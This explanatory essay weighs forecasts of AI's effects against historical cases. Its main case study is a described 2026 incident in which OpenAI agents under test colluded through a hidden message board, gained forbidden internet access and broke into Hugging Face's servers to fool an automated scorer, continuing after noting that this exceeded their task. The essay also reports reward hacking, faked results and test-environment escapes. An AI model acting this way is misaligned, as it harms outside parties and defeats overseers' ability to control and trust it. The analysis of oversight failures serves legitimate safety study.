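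These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company and read transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that they had noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

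Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents soon found a shortcut to the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way, and they looked for ways to fool it.

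Early press reports, including one in Fortune (2026), described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI still gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. Either way, the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

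Many agents wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond their task, but continued. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, told Scientific American that the outcome was "clearly unintended". Whether it was also unanticipated depends on how narrowly one describes it.

### Who had written it down

In 2016 OpenAI published the case of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle and hit the same targets for points. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns its score in a way its designers did not intend. An article in Fortune (2026) suggested that *The Terminator* (1984), in which an AI system starts a nuclear war, now looked like a forecast. The film only slightly resembles software trying to pass a test, and the boat race case is a much closer match.

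In September 2024, OpenAI reported a closer precedent, in which a model was given a hacking exercise whose target failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target and obtained the answer. It had gained access to the system running the test, though on a very small scale and without reaching another company. By the summer of 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

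In October 2024, users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, gave a 95% chance that, before 2033, someone would report an AI independently breaking into another computer system. That December they gave a 5% chance of such a report by the end of the year, and Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) records that there was none.

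Later forecasts put AI escapes too far in the future. In July 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI gaining access to systems outside its designated environment was July 2028. By November, the median had moved to 20 November 2028, with a quarter of the probability before April 2027 (Metaculus, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems*, 2025). The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026, more than two years before that median. However, only 16 people had contributed forecasts, and on a generous reading, the small escape of September 2024 had arguably already met the description.

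The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, had run exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), they suggested that monitoring lagged well behind what the models could do. The exercises gave no date or probability, so they cannot be judged right or wrong as forecasts, and the paper's title claims more than they can support. But the concern about monitoring was sound. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Anthropic, a rival AI company, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three earlier break-ins at other organisations, the first in April, that it had not noticed.

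The scale of the cooperation was more surprising than the escape. Researchers had written about AI agents secretly colluding, including in a 2024 paper by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, but nobody seems to have previously described hundreds of separately tested agents organising themselves through a message board. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour carried over from training in which it had deliberately let agents work together.

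OpenAI had seen signs of it before July. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The service that carried the messages broke down on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the breakdown did not know the board existed. The agents had a new one running by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

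## Arguments from these cases to advanced AI

People who are calm about AI and those alarmed by it often cite the same history. Radar, radioisotopes, time-sharing and the ARPANET are relevant to five of their arguments but cannot settle any of them, because all four cases became famous for their surprises.

### Whether forecasts deserve any weight

Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, quote a National Academies remark that experts of every kind have an "almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting the long-run consequences of technological innovations". Anyone who accepts this and thinks AI forecasters are no better than their predecessors should give little weight to present hopes and fears about AI. Cuéllar and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They assume that progress will continue or speed up, propose 18 milestones for research,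 and allow that AI may be an exception to the pattern.

The remark exaggerates. Forecasts of what engineers would build came true about half the time, and even the predictions three science fiction writers made about the economy and culture came true 35% of the time. AI forecasts seem to show a similar gap between technical and social predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who argue against his view of the future, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They add that his predictions of social effects mostly got even the direction of change wrong, and he has conceded this.

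A planner's mistaken forecast also does not show that nobody could have predicted the outcome. Larry Roberts had thought of electronic mail by 1967, although he ranked it low among the ARPANET's uses, and Leo Szilard patented the chain reaction soon after Rutherford dismissed atomic power. But in 1934 it was hard to know whether to believe Szilard or Rutherford.

Uncertainty is not a reason for calm either. Someone who ignores every forecast still has to plan, and usually assumes the future will be like the present, which is also a forecast. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. He thinks this would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", which worries him, and he is not sure that society is ready.

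Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower and better argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither kind of evidence, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't justify ignoring the dangers. With radar and the ARPANET, somebody had usually named an effect early, but people misjudged how much it would matter.

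### Whether the surprises were good

Most of the later uses of radar and radioisotopes were welcome, so an optimist may expect the same of AI. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, takes a similar view of jobs. When Warrier (2026), in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, asked him whether the world wants a technology that creates unemployment, he replied that the Industrial Revolution had also disrupted people's earnings but eventually benefited them.

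The benefits took a long time to reach workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* (2026) makes a similar point about the Luddites, whose livelihoods the new machines destroyed. The article adds that AI may take over the routine work through which graduates learn an industry, and a count of lost jobs would not show that harm.

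Histories of technology also tend to overstate the share of unexpected consequences that were good. A welcome use attracts customers, and its developers later celebrate the anniversary, as Brookhaven did with technetium. Harms are more likely to stay hidden, as when American officials kept the plutonium injections of the 1940s largely out of public view until the 1990s.

Suppose, even so, that the four cases were a fair sample and that none of them led to a catastrophe. If every new technology has a probability $q$ of causing one, four in a row escape with probability

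$$(1-q)^4$$

which is above 5% for any $q$ below about 53%. Four escapes therefore say very little about the risk. A hundred would bring the limit down to about 3%, which is still alarming if the catastrophe is human extinction. Nor could a historian ever add such a case to the sample, since nobody would be left to write it up.

The optimist's answer that people have introduced thousands of technologies and survived them all is reassuring only if AI resembles those technologies. Ravindran himself does not treat all technologies alike. He wants investors to stop funding research into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and compares this work to human cloning, which he thinks scientists were right to leave alone.

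### Watching first and correcting later

If effects are hard to predict, it may be best to release a technology, watch what happens and correct the mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor lean this way in AI as Normal Technology, writing that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects they could not foresee, because prediction offers only "false comfort". The approach works if somebody notices a harm while it is still practical to correct.

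Software is easier to withdraw than physical products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much, whereas nobody could have removed a faulty refrigerant from the world's kitchens that quickly. But people can become dependent on a product long before anyone builds a factory for it. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's underlying model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the old one protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

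The time available depends on how fast use spreads. Suppose that a share $s$ of the population uses a product when the first signs of harm appear, that use doubles every $d$ years, and that a response takes $L$ years. By then the share is

$$s \times 2^{L/d}$$

if growth has not slowed. With 1% of people using the product at first and a response that takes three years, fewer than 3% are using it by the end if use doubles every two years. If it doubles every six months, 64% are. Three years is not slow for a government. Thirteen passed between the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons and the international agreement to restrict them.

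Some effects of AI appear before release. The agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another about ten weeks before an alarm alerted OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face, although one of the company's teams had seen some of the messages in the meantime.

In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026), the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel writes that political inaction was justifiable at first because nobody knew whether the claims about AI would hold up. He changed his mind after AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems over the summer and committed, by his count, at least 20 felonies. He now wants voters and their representatives to take control of dangerous AI experiments immediately. This is a fair use of the watch-and-correct argument, since watching makes sense only if some evidence would make the watcher act.

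### AI as normal technology

How much time people have to react depends partly on whether AI will spread faster than earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will not. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will change society over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They do not mean that it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

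"AI as Normal Technology" separates four things that people often treat as one: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting individuals or firms to adopt those products, and their wider spread through society. Each has its own speed limit, and a better method does little to speed up the other three. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors brought factories little extra productivity. Owners gained much only when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how people worked.

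Medicine provides a recent example. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the program's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Outside medicine, people adopt AI quickly but spend little time using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

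The older cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new technology spreads slowly. A cheap microwave oven reached American kitchens 22 years after Percy Spencer applied for his patent on microwave cooking, and it took almost thirty years from the first ARPANET mail for half of American adults to get online. So far, the economy of 2026 supports their view too. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but accepts that American growth has been average, that unemployment is below 5%, and that employment has grown even in some jobs that looked vulnerable.

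Programming is a harder test, because AI has advanced furthest there. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies. A year earlier, many people had expected this to make software engineers obsolete. The companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* similarly accepts that AI will transform the whole economy but doubts that this will happen by 2030.

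The main objection to arguing from these cases is that AI differs in kind from them. Unlike a radar set, an AI agent can make plans and help design a better AI agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that people might lose control of systems that can fully build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

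How fast such a process would run is uncertain. In a simple model, each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement $r$ times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

and the process fades, but if $r$ is 1 or more, it runs away. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this model that puts $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2, for a total gain of 11% to 25%. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next.

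METR, the testing organisation, has since studied Anthropic's progress from the inside. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration there, perhaps 80%. METR was estimating AI's share of the acceleration, whereas Naam asked whether the process could sustain itself, so the guess doesn't directly contradict him. METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

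Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove the limits that matter most. An AI system that redesigned itself overnight would still need patients for a drug trial and firms willing to change how they work. They also think people can control a system without being sure of its aims, by limiting its access to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

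In September 2026, Narayanan qualified his view by accepting that "full" self-improvement, with no people in the process, could upset the balance. He considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He still expects people to be needed between the tasks that AI performs, and regards this as a safeguard as well as a bottleneck.

The break-in at Hugging Face counts partly against Narayanan and Kapoor. They had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and they expected the paperclip robot to fail safely in an early test. These agents harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing them. But the agents escaped through an internal service that gave them more access than they needed, and stricter use of the ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might well have stopped them.

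Their essay also includes predictions that could count against their argument if they failed. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which people gave £20 to charity, since people often give willingly. A program that raised more money than professional fundraisers would therefore not refute the prediction about persuasion, and it is hard to see what ethical experiment would.

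### Dangers that people foresee before the uses

Szilard saw that a chain reaction could be dangerous before he knew which element would sustain one. If the possible loss is large enough, society may have to act on such a warning before it has much evidence. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now argues for doing so with AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until their safety methods are much better.

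Many dangers that people feared never came. Critics of the telegraph in the 19th century worried that news in short bursts would destroy patience for careful thought. More recently, many people predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this had not happened, but that AI companions had surprised most observers. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one wave of alarm about AI in every year since 2023.

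Acting on a mistaken fear can do harm. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed requiring a way for officials to read private messages, because it feared criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. It also began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

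A list of fears that came to nothing is misleading because it includes dangers that people averted. Someone who looked only at today's ozone layer might conclude that the chemists who warned about it in 1974 were wrong. A correct warning also does not always lead to a good decision. In 1939 Szilard helped persuade the American government to begin work on a bomb. He feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close to doing so.

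Narayanan and Kapoor suggest treating the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' or users' intentions, like the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further observations almost ruled out an impact. The comparison supports spending on research. But observing the asteroid did not bring it closer, whereas researchers learn about advanced AI partly by building it.

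How certain someone must be before acting depends on what the action costs. Let $p$ be the probability of the danger, $H$ the harm it would do, $k$ the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and $c$ its cost. The measure is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{c}{kH}$$

Suppose the harm is 1,000 units and a measure halves its probability. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worthwhile when the initial probability is above 0.2%, but if it costs 40, the probability has to exceed 8%. Two people who put the probability at 0.5% and 20% would both support the measure at a cost of 1 unit, but only the second would support it at 40.

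They may also disagree about whether a measure reduces the risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one model would then affect every product that relied on it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows.

People who expect very different futures can still work together on measures whose value does not depend on who is right. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) is a joint statement by people with such different expectations. Three expected AI to radically transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual economic growth.

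### What researchers do about consequences

People who build AI could start by considering its consequences themselves. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists and found that none considered consequences as a regular part of their research, although 18 had seen their own work have unintended effects. Ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none.

Some researchers relied on their university's ethics board. American rules direct these boards to protect a study's participants and not to consider its wider effects on society. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that hardly anyone would use a research prototype. One researcher had believed this until the public flooded a demonstration program with over a million inputs designed to make it fail. The researcher spent nights repairing it and finally published a disclaimer. Another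 had worked on computer vision that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and said, "that is kind of why they were funding us".

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried to make researchers look ahead by requiring every paper to describe its possible effects on society. It later replaced the requirement with a checklist. Several interviewees called such statements superficial. Researchers write them after the work is finished, and reviewers seldom take them into account. None of the 20 interviewees had used the card sets that designers have made for thinking about side effects.

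Thirteen of the researchers changed later work after something unexpected happened. Some altered a project, and others abandoned one or asked an expert for help. But they had few ways to pass on what they had learned, because a published paper is hard to amend. Do and colleagues recommend collecting past cases, rewarding people who find harmful effects, and asking outsiders to comment on research plans. The suggestions are sensible, but the study did not test them, and it dates from before chatbots became widespread.

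### Records, monitoring and outside checks

Recording a prediction makes hindsight and selective memory easier to detect, though it does not make the prediction more accurate. Because Kokotajlo had published his essay, he could not plausibly claim later to have foreseen the social effects, and his critics could not deny that he had been right about the technology. By contrast, the bets that OpenAI's staff made on ChatGPT's popularity are known only through a magazine report.

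Monitoring can catch effects that nobody predicted. Cuéllar and colleagues call for randomised trials before companies release AI for high-stakes uses, and for continued checks afterwards. Epic's sepsis program shows why both matter, since its faults became clear only in real hospitals. But public information about harm is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public list of failures, draws on news reports and so misses failures that journalists do not cover. They suggest requiring companies to report harmful events.

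A company can also collect the evidence but fail to read it or act on it. Anthropic had records of its models' three break-ins at other organisations but discovered the break-ins only when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but continued the tests. Both companies had adequate logs, and the weakness was in who looked at them and who had the authority to stop the work.

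Outside evaluators have done better in 2026, at least at explaining what went wrong. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research corrected the early view that the agents were mainly trying to steal answers, and METR's later study of Anthropic gave the public its first outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But the companies decided what the evaluators could see, and in the Hugging Face case the evaluators arrived only after the damage was done. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people on both sides of the debate wanted transparency and independent audits, but that the American government had taken no concrete action on either.

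### Staged release and reversible decisions

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a few users before everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model so they can find and repair flaws in their software. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government offices often lack the staff to use the extra time. That time is also short, because models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best private ones, according to the estimate in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson.

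They also concede in the same reply that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A hospital may take years to approve a program, but a criminal can use it on the day it appears. A staged release therefore helps mainly if defenders use the extra months to make repairs. No release schedule could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during testing.

David Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct has new supporters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper which argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how AI will develop. The paper's proposals include emergency plans and technology for verifying international agreements. A government can abandon these preparations if the danger recedes.

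Publishing a model for anyone to download is much harder to undo, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour such releases because they spread power and let more people study the risks. They acknowledge that the same policy could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. A government could stop further releases but would have no practical way to retrieve models already downloaded.
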